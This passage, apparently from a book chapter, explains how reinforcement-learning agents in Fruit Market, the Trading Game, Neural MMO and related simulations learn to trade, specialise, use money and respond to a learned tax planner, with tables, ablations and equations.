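Economists explain prices with two curves. The supply curve shows how much sellers would offer at each price, and it normally rises because a higher price makes more work worthwhile. The demand curve shows how much buyers would want to buy at each price, and it normally falls. The two quantities are equal at the price where the curves cross. At a higher price some goods would go unsold, and at a lower price some buyers would go without, so someone would have a reason to change their terms.

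An experimenter who runs one market sees one price and one quantity, which is a single point where the curves cross. To find the shape of a curve, the experimenter has to move the other one. Suppose that when an apple costs $P$ bananas, buyers want $120 - 40P$ apples and sellers bring $20 + 60P$. The two quantities are equal when

$$120 - 40P = 20 + 60P,$$

which gives $P = 1$ and 80 apples. Now suppose extra apple trees lead sellers to bring 50 more apples at every price, so that supply becomes $70 + 60P$. The market settles at a price of 0.5 and 100 apples. Buyers have not changed, so both results lie on the demand curve $120 - 40P$, and a line through them shows part of it. A change in supply has revealed demand.

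The same method can trace the supply curve if demand shifts instead. If sellers go back to $20 + 60P$ and buyers want 50 more apples at every price, the market settles at a price of 1.5 and 110 apples, which lies on the same supply curve as the original point. The two curves are hard to separate in records of real markets because both are usually moving at once, but in a simulation the experimenter can hold one fixed.

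Johanson and colleagues used supply and demand curves, which are not built into Fruit Market's code, to describe the behaviour of trained agents and to check whether it changed in the expected directions. They trained a separate population from scratch for each condition and compared the results, a procedure economists call comparative statics. This shows the behaviour agents settle into when they have experienced only one condition, but not how a population used to plentiful apples would cope with a sudden shortage.

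### Changing the number of trees

The researchers changed the supply of apples by varying the density of apple trees in seven steps, from one-fifth to five times the normal density. Apple trees covered about 3 per cent of the open tiles at the lowest density and 75 per cent at the highest. To change demand, the researchers varied the density of banana trees over the same range. Because agents barter bananas for apples, a good banana harvest increases demand for apples, as higher wages would in an economy with money.

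The apple-tree experiments traced a demand curve that sloped gently downwards. An apple traded for more than one banana when apple trees were rare and for less than one when they were common. This change in price is more informative than the rise in apple production, because agents would have grown more apples with more trees even without trade.

Varying the number of banana trees was a stricter test of supply because the apple trees stayed the same, so any change in the apple harvest had to come from the Apple Farmers' choices. The price again moved in the expected direction. Apples were cheap when bananas were rare and expensive when bananas were plentiful, and with twice as many banana trees an apple cost 1.5 bananas. The apple harvest changed much less. It fell when bananas were rare and rose only slightly with three or five times the usual number of banana trees. With price on the vertical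 axis, as is standard in economics, this produces a very steep supply curve.

The penalties for work in Fruit Market help to explain the steepness. Even at the lowest possible price, three apples for one banana, the two apples from a single tree are worth about 5.3 points to an Apple Farmer, who loses 2.5 points by walking ten tiles to reach them. The farmer therefore gains from picking almost any apple within reach at any price, so a higher price brings few extra apples to market.

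Johanson and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty for walking. With no penalty, the supply curve was almost vertical. With a penalty of 1 point per tile, four times the normal amount, trade largely disappeared, and agents still grew apples but ate them. The penalty evidently has to fall within a narrow range for labour to matter while still allowing trade to develop, although the researchers did not test values between 0.25 and 1.

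The supply curve looks better, with a much gentler slope, if the graph leaves out apples that farmers grew and ate themselves. When banana trees were at a fifth of normal density, agents sold almost no apples, and when apple trees were at five times normal density, growers ate about a third of the crop. Farmers thus seem to have responded to higher prices mainly by selling apples they would otherwise have eaten, with little change in how many they picked. In their summary for DeepMind's website, Johanson and colleagues used this version of the graph and wrote that the results replicate the curves in introductory courses. The curves do slope in the right directions, but the summary obscures how little production responded to price.

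### Changing the value of an apple

The researchers also tried to shift demand most directly, by changing the agents' reward for eating apples, but these experiments were less successful. In one set, they multiplied this reward by factors from 0.2 to 5 for all agents. The price responded consistently, but the number of apples that agents grew hardly changed.

At the top of this range, an Apple Farmer earned 5 points for an apple and 8 for a banana. A one-for-one swap now gained it only 3 points, not counting the effort of finding a partner, and Apple Farmers ate many of their own apples. At a higher apple price, both sides could still have done far better by trading than by eating their own fruit. At three bananas per apple, the Apple Farmer would have received 24 points instead of 5, and the Banana Farmer 40 instead of 3.

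Johanson and colleagues repeated the experiment but changed the apple reward only for Banana Farmers, to remove the temptation for growers to eat their crop. An apple was worth up to 40 points to Banana Farmers and always 1 point to its growers. Raising the reward increased neither the price nor the harvest. Cutting it to a half or a third of its normal value lowered the price, but growers picked as many apples as before. The researchers had expected Banana Farmers to outbid each other by offering two bananas for an apple, since the matching rule would have served those offers first, but apparently they did not.

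A possible explanation is that apples were already a bargain at the ordinary reward. A Banana Farmer that swaps one for one gives up 1 point and gets 8, and raising the 8 to 40 does not turn any bad trade into a good one. In both cases it gains by getting as many apples as it can. The limit is the number of bananas it can offer, which depends on the trees, and those were the same throughout. On this account, the agents' prices follow how much fruit each side brings to market and largely ignore how much each side values the other's fruit, whereas real demand depends on both. The paper calls the supply-and-demand results as a whole a partial success, which is more accurate than the website's statement that agents react appropriately to such changes.

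### A marketplace with fixed prices

In all these experiments, the researchers could influence the price only indirectly, so they added a "marketplace", a fixed square on the map that buys and sells fruit at a constant rate and never runs out. Agents trade with it exactly as they trade with each other. For example, it might give three bananas for an apple and an apple for three bananas.

When the marketplace was in the middle of the map, agents adopted its price even when trading with each other. This happened at all seven rates the researchers tried, from three apples for one banana to one apple for three bananas. If the marketplace gives three bananas for an apple, an Apple Farmer has no reason to accept less from a neighbour. When the marketplace traded at one for one, it took part in about 900 of the 1,200 exchanges in an average episode.

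At higher prices, agents grew more apples and ate fewer, as theory predicts. Production rose noticeably between the lowest prices but hardly at all above 0.67 bananas per apple. When the researchers raised the cost of walking to 1 point per tile, production rose smoothly with price across the whole range. Farmers picked apples near the marketplace even at low prices, and went further out or crossed water only at high ones. The same walking cost had almost eliminated trade when agents were left to trade on their own.

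The agents could adjust their labour to the price, as long as labour was demanding and the price was reliable. The marketplace stayed in one place and always offered the same trade, so trading with it was much easier to learn than trading among sixteen agents that are all still learning. It also created and absorbed fruit without limit, so, unlike in an ordinary market, the quantities grown and eaten did not have to balance.

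To find out how far this influence reached, Johanson and colleagues moved the marketplace outwards through seven locations. In the first four, which ran from the centre to the edge of the area where trees grow, agents still made every exchange at its price. The last three were in a barren strip beyond the trees, where its influence fell sharply. At the first of these, prices among the agents began to drift back towards one for one. At the last, agents made nearly all exchanges at or close to that rate.

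A marketplace that exchanged one apple for one banana lost all its customers once it was outside the growing area, because agents could get the same rate nearer by. A marketplace that paid three bananas for an apple still attracted some sellers at the furthest location. Apples then sold for three bananas within a few steps of the marketplace and one banana everywhere else.

### Different prices in different places

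The researchers next tried to get local prices without fixing any of them. It helps that agents learned to trade at every range from 1 tile to 20, though more slowly when partners had to stand side by side. When the range is short, agents have to carry fruit in their inventories to move it between places, so a shortage in one place can persist even when there is plenty elsewhere.

The new map had three square regions in a row. Nine in ten trees were apple trees in the left-hand region and banana trees in the right-hand region, while the middle region had equal numbers of each. Each of the population's 24 agents had a permanent role and starting region, and every episode drew two Apple Farmers and two Banana Farmers for each region. Populations trained on three versions of the map. "No Walls" let agents walk anywhere. "Walls" separated the regions with a barrier one tile thick, which agents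 could trade across but not walk through. "Thick Walls" widened the barrier to eight tiles, which prevented trade as well.

| Map | Apple-rich region | Middle region | Banana-rich region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Walls | 1 apple for 1 banana | 1 for 1 | 1 for 1 |
| Walls | Between 3 for 2 and 1 for 1, at the barrier | Very little trade away from the barriers | Between 2 for 3 and 1 for 1, at the barrier |
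| Thick Walls | 3 apples for 1 banana | 1 for 1 | 1 apple for 3 bananas |

When agents could move freely, they carried fruit towards the middle and a single price held across the map. When a barrier prevented any trade across it, the price in each outer region went to the limit set by the available offers. Thin walls led to prices between these two outcomes.

The agents collectively earned most without walls and least with thick ones, but some of them did better behind thick walls. Banana Farmers in the apple-rich region had a skill that was scarce there. When thin walls let in bananas from outside, these farmers lost much of their advantage and their reward fell. Apple Farmers in the same region gained because they could now sell to buyers outside. No one designed this split between winners and losers into Fruit Market, but it is often also at issue in arguments over trade barriers between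 countries.

### When farmers become merchants

When prices differ between regions, an agent can profit by buying fruit where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. On the "Walls" map, only agents in the middle region can trade with both sides. They used this position to earn more than anyone else, but with the normal number of trees, none of them became merchants. The Apple Farmers among them sold apples and never bought any, and the Banana Farmers did the same with bananas, since they had enough fruit of their own to sell.

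Johanson and colleagues then reduced the number of trees in the middle region. With three quarters or half the normal number, agents there earned less but did not become merchants. With a quarter, some began buying the fruit they were best at growing in order to resell it. The first halving of the trees reduced the reward of the middle region's agents by about 40 per cent, while the second, which led some to become merchants, reduced it by only a further 9 per cent.

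An Apple Farmer could profit by trading at two borders. At the banana-rich border, it sold two apples for three bananas. At the apple-rich border, it used one of those bananas to buy three apples. This left it with one more apple than it started with, plus two bananas to eat. To do this, it had to save a banana that was worth 8 points as food and trade it for apples that were worth only 3. That trade is worthwhile only if the agent has learned that it can sell the apples back at the banana-rich border.

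Not all eight agents in the middle region learned this. The averages below are from the last quarter of training, with a quarter of the normal number of trees. "Own fruit" means apples for Apple Farmers and bananas for Banana Farmers.

| Agent | Own fruit grown | Own fruit bought | Share bought | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Farmer 1 | 47.7 | 51.8 | 52% | 900 |
| Apple Farmer 2 | 51.3 | 56.8 | 53% | 990 |
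| Apple Farmer 3 | 58.7 | 23.7 | 29% | 804 |
| Apple Farmer 4 | 68.6 | 0 | 0% | 748 |
| Banana Farmer 1 | 40.9 | 44.6 | 52% | 1,289 |
| Banana Farmer 2 | 55.6 | 0 | 0% | 941 |
| Banana Farmer 3 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 43% | 1,185 |
| Banana Farmer 4 | 55.5 | 0 | 0% | 927 |

Apple Farmer 3 took up buying only late in training, so the researchers did not count it as a merchant. They counted the two Apple Farmers and two Banana Farmers that had relied on buying for longer. The Apple Farmer merchants earned 22 per cent more than the other Apple Farmers, and the Banana Farmer merchants earned 32 per cent more than the other Banana Farmers. This is not a controlled comparison, since nobody assigned agents to the occupation, and those that discovered it may have been more capable in other ways. But the flow of fruit supports the explanation that being a merchant raised their earnings, because the merchants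 grew less than their neighbours, sold more and ate more of the fruit they preferred.

Agents with the same role and surroundings ended up making their living in different ways. This is a stronger form of division of labour than in hide-and-seek, and it depended on the agents having separate networks. Merchants could profit only after a price difference arose, and it arose only because other agents had already learned to grow, sell and adjust their terms. The merchants are therefore a good example of an autocurriculum without a contest between teams.

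With a tenth of the normal trees, three of the four agents of each kind became merchants. On average, fewer than three trees grew in the whole middle region, too few to feed four agents, so the agents nearly had to trade. The merchants among the Apple Farmers bought 80 per cent of their apples. The one Apple Farmer that barely bought any earned 182 points per episode, while the others earned between 692 and 1,090. Johanson and colleagues concentrated on the case with a quarter of the trees because farming was still a workable alternative to trade there.

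No merchants appeared on the open map, "No Walls", even though conditions seemed to allow them. With a tenth of the usual trees in the middle, the two outer regions settled on very different prices, and any agent could have carried fruit between them. But all the Apple Farmers still sold only apples, and all the Banana Farmers only bananas. Agents that started in the middle split their time about evenly between the outer regions, where trees were plentiful. They earned between 1,120 and 1,175 points per episode, while merchants on the equivalent map with walls averaged 831. With walls, agents could get fruit from other regions only by trading, but on the open map they could walk over and pick it themselves.

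## What must an environment supply before agents will trade?

Agents learned to be traders and merchants in Fruit Market after its designers had adjusted the environment over several years. In the earliest version, from 2018, agents did not learn to trade. Johanson and colleagues later ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a design, to find out which adjustments had led to trade. Garbus and Pollack then got agents to swap food without a trading mechanism, but only by heavily penalizing agents for spending the night anywhere except beside a fire.

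### A reason to keep some fruit

Fruit Market's hunger penalty takes a point from an agent on each step once it has gone 30 steps without eating. When the researchers removed the penalty, agents made almost no exchanges and earned much less. The penalty can only subtract points, and trained agents hardly ever incur it, so it must raise earnings by changing what agents get to try early in training.

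Johanson and colleagues considered two explanations for the missing trade. Agents might be eating their fruit too soon, so they had none left to offer and never learned what they could get for it. Or they might be picking the wrong fruit. Standing on a ripe banana tree earns an Apple Farmer an average of 0.8 points per step, while a ripe apple tree gives 2 points and then nothing for 50 steps. Without the hunger penalty, Apple Farmers picked mostly bananas, which Banana Farmers have little reason to buy.

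Hunger could help with either problem, since it gives an agent a reason to carry a spare apple and to visit trees that reliably yield fruit. To separate the explanations, the researchers ran a condition called "Restricted No Hunger", which had no hunger penalty and cut the chance of picking the other role's fruit from 5 per cent to zero. Apple Farmers could pick only apples, so they always picked something they could sell, but they still had no reason to save it. If eating too soon had been the whole obstacle, these agents would not have traded either.

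The agents did trade, so picking the wrong fruit was part of the problem. But trade rose sharply only after about 30 million steps, later than with the hunger penalty. Until then the agents carried almost nothing, so eating too soon evidently delays trade even when it does not prevent it.

The hunger penalty is an example of reward shaping, which adds a reward or penalty to make a behaviour easier to discover. It does not involve offers or trading partners. Even without the penalty, the agents would have been better off trading, but they did not discover this.

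### Simpler actions, less trade

Fruit Market's 18 offers and automatic swap were also a compromise. The designers would have preferred agents to work out an exchange from simpler actions, so they tried replacing the offers with either two Drop actions, which put an apple or a banana on the ground, or two Give actions, which hand one to the nearest agent. In both versions, agents tried the new actions briefly and then stopped using them.

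An agent that has just dropped an apple gains most in the short run by picking it back up and eating it. Giving the apple directly to another agent is quicker than dropping it, but the recipient can keep it and give nothing in return. Johanson and colleagues believe that groups of people would learn to trade by dropping and giving goods, and conclude that current agents cannot.

Another experiment kept the offers but matched only exact opposites, so "one apple for two bananas" would trade only with "two bananas for one apple". For two untrained agents standing together with three fruit each, this reduces the number of action pairs that lead to a trade from 36 to 9 out of 784. With equal numbers of trees, agents still easily learned to trade. After 100 million steps they made about 500 exchanges per episode, compared with 200 under the normal rule, although each exchange moved one fruit in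 each direction instead of three.

Problems arose when prices had to change. Four of the 14 conditions with different numbers of trees had almost no trade. With two or five times the usual number of banana trees, an apple cost 0.67 bananas, although the extra bananas should have pushed its price above 1. The orderly response of prices to scarcity in Fruit Market therefore depends a good deal on the rule that matches generous offers first.

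Another version replaced the 18 offers with four actions that change a standing offer by adding or removing one apple or one banana. The agents learned to enter what they wanted before what they would give, which avoids trading by accident on a half-finished offer. With equal numbers of apple and banana trees, they made half as many exchanges as in the usual version. In ten of the 14 conditions they made almost none.

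### One side asks, the other accepts

Both agents in Fruit Market must normally post offers to trade, so neither can simply accept the other's offer as people do in ordinary barter. Johanson and colleagues added two actions, "Buy Apple" and "Buy Banana", which immediately accept the best offer within range that the agent has enough fruit to meet. Agents then traded more and earned more in total, but most of the gain went to Banana Farmers. They earned almost 1,500 points per episode, while Apple Farmers earned just over 1,000, about what each group had earned before.

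The rules did not favour Banana Farmers, but the Apple Farmers stopped making offers and learned only to accept them. The Banana Farmers alternated between offering one banana for two apples and offering two. The average price settled at 0.83 bananas per apple, which is consistent with one sale in three at the lower price. The researchers suspect that each Banana Farmer used the low offer to earn more per sale and the high one to undercut its rivals.

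In all 14 conditions, one role made the offers and the other accepted them, and the price moved in favour of the role that made the offers. Accepting is easier to learn than offering, because there are only two ways to accept but 18 possible offers. The role that learns to accept first stops exploring, and the other role then learns how much it can ask for. The result resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can take the proposal or get nothing. The accept action also distorted the supply curve, since agents grew fewer apples at the highest apple prices than at lower ones. The main experiments left the action out, even though it made the population richer.

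Whether agents learn to trade depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rules. With A2C, an older policy-gradient method, agents did not learn to trade in the standard Fruit Market. Eight of the 16 agents never did better than an agent that stands still and never eats, which scores −970 because it loses a point to hunger at each of the last 970 steps. Two of the other eight averaged well below zero. On the smaller maps of 2018 and 2019, which had fewer possible offers, A2C agents usually did trade, but only one for one, and trade sometimes stopped for hundreds of episodes. When agents fail to trade, as they did with Drop and Give, the learning algorithm may be as much the cause as the actions available to them.

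### A fire to gather round

The Trading Game relies on dropping food and picking it up, the same kind of actions that Fruit Market's agents abandoned. Each morning, two patches of fruits appear on the left of the map and two patches of greens on the right, with five units in each patch. At every step, each agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it holds, earning 1 point if it has both foods and 0.1 if it has only one.

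Day and night last 24 steps each, and a day is long enough to clear only one patch. To collect both foods, an agent has to stay out after dark, when it loses points in proportion to the darkness, up to 10 per step at midnight. At night, only the three-by-three square of cells around the campfire is fully lit.

After about 10,000 training iterations, agents had learned to forage by day and sit by the fire at night, eating what they had collected. They did not trade for roughly the next 45,000 iterations. Their scores barely changed in that time, so Garbus and Pollack found it hard to predict whether a given version of the game would ever lead to trade. The first exchanges totalled half a unit of food over three nights. Trade took thousands more iterations to settle at about nine units of each food over three nights, and a pair needed up to four days of computing time to trade reliably.

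The agents usually form two pairs, and partners trade by each dropping half a unit of food and changing places, a routine that Garbus and Pollack call drop-swap. Two agents on the same square could trade more simply, without moving, but none of the agents learned to do that.

### Cheating, theft and bait

Garbus and Pollack suspected that partners kept their distance to protect themselves. If an agent is still next to its food when its partner tries to cheat, it has time to take the food back. To test this, they overrode the actions of trained agents to make them cheat in two ways. In one version, the cheating agent dropped food, waited for its partner to do the same, then picked its own food back up and tried to take its partner's. In the other, it dropped nothing and tried to take the food its partner had dropped.

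Every partner in every pair took its food back. This is stronger evidence than watching agents trade, because the experimenters created the threat and saw the response. The agents defended such small amounts surprisingly strongly. The researchers estimate that an agent loses 0.5 points when it loses half a unit, and gains about 4.5 from a completed swap. Agents may defend their food because a partner that could take it for nothing would have no reason to offer anything in return.

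The agents were much worse at dealing with outsiders. By steering a member of one pair into the other pair's exchange, the experimenters managed to steal food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief. Others refused to start trading while an outsider stood next to them, or stopped after the first theft. A pair could be wary of one outsider and indifferent to another. Garbus and Pollack speculate that pairs which learned to trade early had more practice against thieves, because their neighbours had no better option than stealing, but they had no good way to measure this.

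In one training run, the agents divided the food differently. One agent collected both foods, so it had little reason to trade. The blue and orange agents shared a fruit patch, and the pink agent had a patch of greens to itself. At night, pink dropped some greens away from blue. Orange went to collect them, while pink and blue traded without interruption. The final agents from this run did this in every evaluation.

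The researchers then took control of pink and withheld the greens. Orange moved into the space where pink and blue were trying to trade and positioned itself to take blue's fruit before pink could reach it. Anthropologists use the term "tolerated theft" for animals or people letting others take surplus food because it isn't worth defending. Here, withholding the greens led to a missed swap. The test supports the idea that giving orange the greens kept it away, although the evidence comes from one group of agents, and pink was under human control when orange got in the way.

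### A surplus that changes nothing

In Fruit Market, apples trade for less when apple trees are more common. Garbus and Pollack looked for the same effect by putting six units in each patch of one food and four in each patch of the other. They expected agents to exchange three units of the plentiful food for two of the scarcer one. Early in training, agents often gave away the plentiful food. Once they had learned drop-swap, they settled on a rate close to one for one, with only slightly more of the plentiful food exchanged.

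The researchers don't explain this, but the scoring may be the reason. Suppose one agent has six fruits, its partner has four greens, and they swap two for two. Each can now eat both foods together for 20 steps, which is the best use of the four greens. A third fruit would give the partner only ten more steps of eating fruit alone, worth a single point, and the agent that gave it up would lose about as much. Neither therefore has much to gain from trading three fruits for two greens. In Fruit Market, by contrast, an extra apple is worth 8 points to a Banana Farmer however many it has eaten, so there is always demand for more apples.

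Competition may also matter. A Banana Farmer can choose among several sellers, and sellers who offer more apples trade first. Agents in the Trading Game deal mostly with one partner, and no other agent is offering that partner better terms.

### Do traders need to meet repeatedly?

Trade in the Trading Game depended on the night penalty. When Garbus and Pollack cut the maximum from 10 points per step to 3, agents stayed out after dark to gather both foods and traded very little. They lost more points to darkness and earned less overall than agents under the harsher penalty. As with hunger in Fruit Market, a penalty that agents could mostly avoid left them better off.

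Slightly more food changed hands with no night penalty than with the mild one, but almost none of it was trade. Agents dropped food they would never eat, others picked it up, and hardly any of them gave anything back. Ten days of training did not change this.

Garbus and Pollack think the fire worked because it repeatedly brought the same agents together. They compare it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating pays in a single round but cooperation can pay when the same players keep meeting and can respond to each other. This might also explain why Fruit Market's agents gave up on Drop and Give, since they roamed a larger world and met many different partners.

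Agents without a night penalty often met while carrying different foods but did not swap them, so occasional meetings were not enough for trade. In another test, the researchers kept each agent's usual partner away from the fire, leaving the agent with a member of the other pair. Many of these new pairs exchanged nothing, and others exchanged only half a unit. Each agent could tell the other three apart, and many had evidently learned to trade with one particular neighbour.

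But some of the new pairs traded nearly as much as established partners, so the routine did not always depend on who the partner was. The test also took place after agents had trained with a regular partner, so it does not show whether they could have learned to trade without one. Lowering the night penalty would not settle this either, because agents would spend less time together and could also collect both foods themselves, so they would no longer need a partner. A cleaner experiment, which neither study includes, would keep the fire, the penalty and the food patches but draw the four agents from a larger population each time.

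The two worlds also differ in other ways that could explain why dropping food led to trade in only one of them.

| | Fruit Market with Drop or Give | Trading Game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in an episode | Ten, drawn from 16 | The same four |
| Eating | Whenever the agent chooses | Automatic, a tenth of a unit per step |
| Value of food | 1 or 8 points per fruit, depending on role | Ten times higher when both foods are eaten together |
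| Reason to specialise | Each role picks one fruit far better | The two foods grow on opposite sides of the map |
| Idle time | None built in | About half of each day, beside the fire |
| Algorithm | V-MPO | PPO |

How quickly agents eat may matter as much as the repeated meetings. Fruit Market's agents had trouble discovering trade partly because they ate everything they had. Agents in the Trading Game cannot eat all their food so quickly. An agent that returns to the fire with four units of fruit eats 2.4 of them during the night and has 1.6 left at dawn, so it always has something to drop and loses little by dropping it.

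Longer training probably does not explain the success. Trade began after 55,000 iterations, or about 110 million steps at 2,000 steps per batch, whereas Fruit Market's agents usually trained for 800 million steps each.

The amount of food also has to be right. Garbus and Pollack report that agents eat the food before they can trade if there is too little, and that if there is too much, an agent can gather fruits one day and greens the next and live on the leftovers without trading. Their game has no built-in offers or prices, but they still had to arrange the map, the clock and the food supply so that agents would meet with something to exchange.

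### Professions in Neural MMO

*Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, by Suarez and Isola, describes eight professions in Neural MMO, a research platform modelled on online role-playing games. Each profession makes items that other professions need. Agents list items on a global market at a price in gold, and other agents buy them. The better goods that agents get this way help them produce even better ones.

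This environment supplies the goods, the market, the money and the interdependence, but agents must learn to choose a profession and stick to it. Suarez and Isola hoped that the system would support research on such emergent specialisation, but their example agents for each profession were scripted. An earlier experiment in *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) came closer to learned specialisation. Separately trained species settled into different niches, although these were not occupations and involved no trade.

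Later competitions tested what agents trained by other teams could do with the market. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) had specialisation and trade in its subtitle, but its teams of specialists were scripted. In the following year's contest, described in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025), entrants could change the rewards used in training. The designers of both winning entries removed the actions for giving away items or gold, which they considered unhelpful when each agent is judged on its own tasks. Agents in Fruit Market had also learned not to give goods away.

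One of the winners rewarded agents for producing a variety of events, including buying and selling, and its designers found that this helped agents learn to use gold. The other rewarded an agent for its highest skill level, to encourage specialisation. A third team had noticed that the standard agents could not use gold to buy or sell. These are useful results about training, but buying, selling and specialising are no longer emergent when a designer rewards agents for them. Suarez's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Neural MMO*, includes long-term strategies, multi-tasking and the pursuit of specific goals among the abilities that agents had shown on the platform, but does not list learned specialisation.

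Some newer designs assign jobs to the agents. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) makes its three agents a miner, a forager and a warrior, and lets them trade materials at any distance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) instead produced a division of labour through learning, by training a language model to assign copies of itself to different roles. In software projects, the share of copies assigned to build fell by 25.8 percentage points, while more of them led or checked the work. But all the copies worked for one collective reward, so they had no reason to trade with each other.

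### From barter to money

Agents can swap apples and bananas directly because each role wants what the other grows. Money becomes useful when wants do not match up like this. The standard model comes from the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright. Suppose Ann makes cloth and wants bread, Ben makes salt and wants cloth, and Cat makes bread and wants salt. No two of them can swap and both get what they want. Ann can still get bread by using salt as money. She trades her cloth for Ben's salt, which she has no use for, and then trades the salt for Cat's bread.

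According to *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, the interesting case is when agents accept a good that is expensive to store only because others will take it. Theorists can show that this arrangement is stable once everyone has adopted it. Since at least 1990, researchers have also studied whether learning agents would arrive at it. That year, one group gave the agents in this model an early form of machine learning based on competing if-then rules. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticizes these models for treating anything that passes from hand to hand as money, and for often leaving unclear what it means for money to emerge.

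Fruit Market's merchants did part of what Ann does. They bought fruit they hardly cared to eat because they had learned that others would take it. But no good can become the usual means of payment when there is only one other good to buy. Johanson and colleagues would like to add more goods and see whether agents settle on one as a currency, and whether it matters that the good is durable or scarce.

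Recent experiments mostly supply the money and study its effects. In *History Matters* (2026), two agents take turns deciding whether to help each other. They use Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. After 5,000 episodes without money, neither agent helped. When they could also pay each other, both helped at all ten of their turns. With money, an agent can be paid for helping immediately, instead of depending on its partner to return the favour later. The researchers had built in the payments, so the agents only had to learn to use them.

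Other studies use agents that run on large language models, whose training data includes text about money and trade. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six such agents in a world where staying active uses energy. The agents could talk, vote and transfer energy to each other, but no one told them to trade. In a world with no work to do, they made no transfers. Across 12 worlds where they could earn energy by solving cybersecurity problems, they made 86 transfers, although none took place in two of those worlds.

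Many of these transfers were aid rather than exchange. Thirty-four went to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, and 32 of those were enough to cover it. In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang made energy symbolic, so running out had no effect. Agents there made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy counted. They still promised each other access to work in return for votes, because access was still scarce. As in the Fruit Market ablations, a means of exchange was not enough without something worth exchanging. The result is less general than the totals suggest, because the world without work was run only once and agents based on OpenAI's GPT models accounted for 39 of the 40 transfers lost when energy became symbolic.

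Money does not necessarily circulate once agents have it. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) gave 100 language-model agents jobs and businesses in a simulated town in Nepal. They then gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each, and 311 rounds later the recipients still held 96.7 per cent of the money. A twelvefold rise in tourist demand increased business revenue more than fourfold, but the extra income did not spread through the town. Replacing the language model changed every measured outcome, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. The agents' handling of money seems to have come mostly from the model's training, and very little from their experience in the town.

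## What happens when a learned government taxes learning agents?

A government can move money from rich agents to poor ones by taxing income, but the agents may respond by working less or by arranging their income to pay less tax. Zheng and colleagues built the AI Economist at Salesforce to study this problem with a government that also learns. The workers learned to specialise according to skill and to shift income between years to save tax. The learned tax rates raised welfare more than a well-known formula from economics, but the size of the advantage depends on the number of workers, the definition of welfare and the way the researchers applied the formula.

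### The workers' problem and the planner's

A worker wants coins and dislikes effort. If worker $i$ has so far accumulated $C_i$ coins after tax and $L_i$ units of labour, its utility $u_i$ is

$$u_i = \frac{C_i^{0.77} - 1}{0.77} - L_i.$$

Its reward at each step is the change in this number. The first term grows more slowly as coins accumulate, so an extra coin adds about 0.35 to the utility of a worker with 100 coins and about 0.20 to that of a worker with 1,000.

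Taxes can discourage work. Suppose a skilled worker with 1,000 coins can earn 22.2 more by building a house, which takes 2.1 units of labour. Without tax, those extra coins are worth about 4.5 units of labour to the worker, so it builds. At a tax rate of 80 per cent, it keeps 4.4 coins. It also gets back a quarter of its own tax, another 4.4 coins, because the government divides all revenue equally among the four workers. The total of 8.9 coins is worth only 1.8 units, so the worker stops building.

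The government is a social planner, a separate learning program whose reward is a measure of everyone's welfare. An episode has ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, which is the share it takes of each additional coin earned in that bracket. The bracket boundaries match those of the US federal income tax, with one coin for every 1,000 dollars, so the top bracket starts at about 510 coins. Each rate is a multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which allows about 1.8 billion combinations of rates. The planner observes workers' incomes, possessions and market activity but not their skill, and the same rates apply to every worker.

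The researchers trained planners on two definitions of welfare. One multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by equality:

$$\text{swf} = \underbrace{\Big(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{gini}\Big)}_{\text{equality}} \times \underbrace{\sum_i C_i}_{\text{productivity}}, \qquad \text{gini} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |C_i - C_j|}{2N\sum_i C_i}.$$

Equality is 1 when all $N$ workers have the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all. If four workers have 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins, equality is 0.67 and the product of equality and total coins is 667. If a tax leaves them with 150, 200, 250 and 300 coins instead, the total falls by 100, but equality rises to 0.81 and the product rises to 733, so the planner prefers the tax.

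The other definition is a weighted average of the workers' utilities,

$$\text{swf} = \sum_i \omega_i u_i, \qquad \omega_i \propto \frac{1}{C_i},$$

with weights that add up to 1. A worker with 100 coins counts four times as much as one with 400. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although the usual utilitarian sum would give every worker the same weight. The two definitions also treat effort differently. Labour lowers utility, so it counts against the weighted average, but the product of equality and productivity counts only coins. A schedule that made everyone work twice as hard for a few more coins could score well on the product.

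### Keeping both levels of learning stable

The workers try to find the best response to the tax rates, and the planner tries to find the rates that give the best results once the workers have responded. Training them together is unstable because the best choice for each side changes as the other learns. Early in training, the planner may try a rate of 100 per cent, which makes work pointless. If the workers then learn to do nothing, the planner collects nothing at any rate and cannot learn that lower rates would have been better.

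Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties one at a time. The first phase of training has no taxes, and the penalty for labour rises gradually from a low level. The second phase lasts a billion steps and introduces taxes, with a maximum rate that rises from 10 to 100 per cent over 27 million steps.

The planner also starts by setting rates almost at random. The training program gives it a bonus for the entropy of its policy,

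$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_p(\tau \mid o)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is the set of tax rates and $o$ is what the planner observes. Entropy is highest when all rates are equally likely. The workers can see the current rates, so a long period of random taxes teaches them how to respond to many different schedules. As the bonus shrinks, the planner becomes free to choose, and by then its choices produce informative responses.

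In the version published in 2022, Zheng and colleagues show how much the planner needs these precautions. Even with them, its reward swings widely early in training. The reward falls as taxes are introduced, then begins to rise at about 30 million steps, when the planner starts optimising. When the researchers reduced the randomness too quickly, the planner failed to improve its results. One reason they give is that the workers' poor choices distorted the reward it was learning from.

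### The Saez formula

The main standard of comparison was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at each level of income $z$:

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e(z)}.$$

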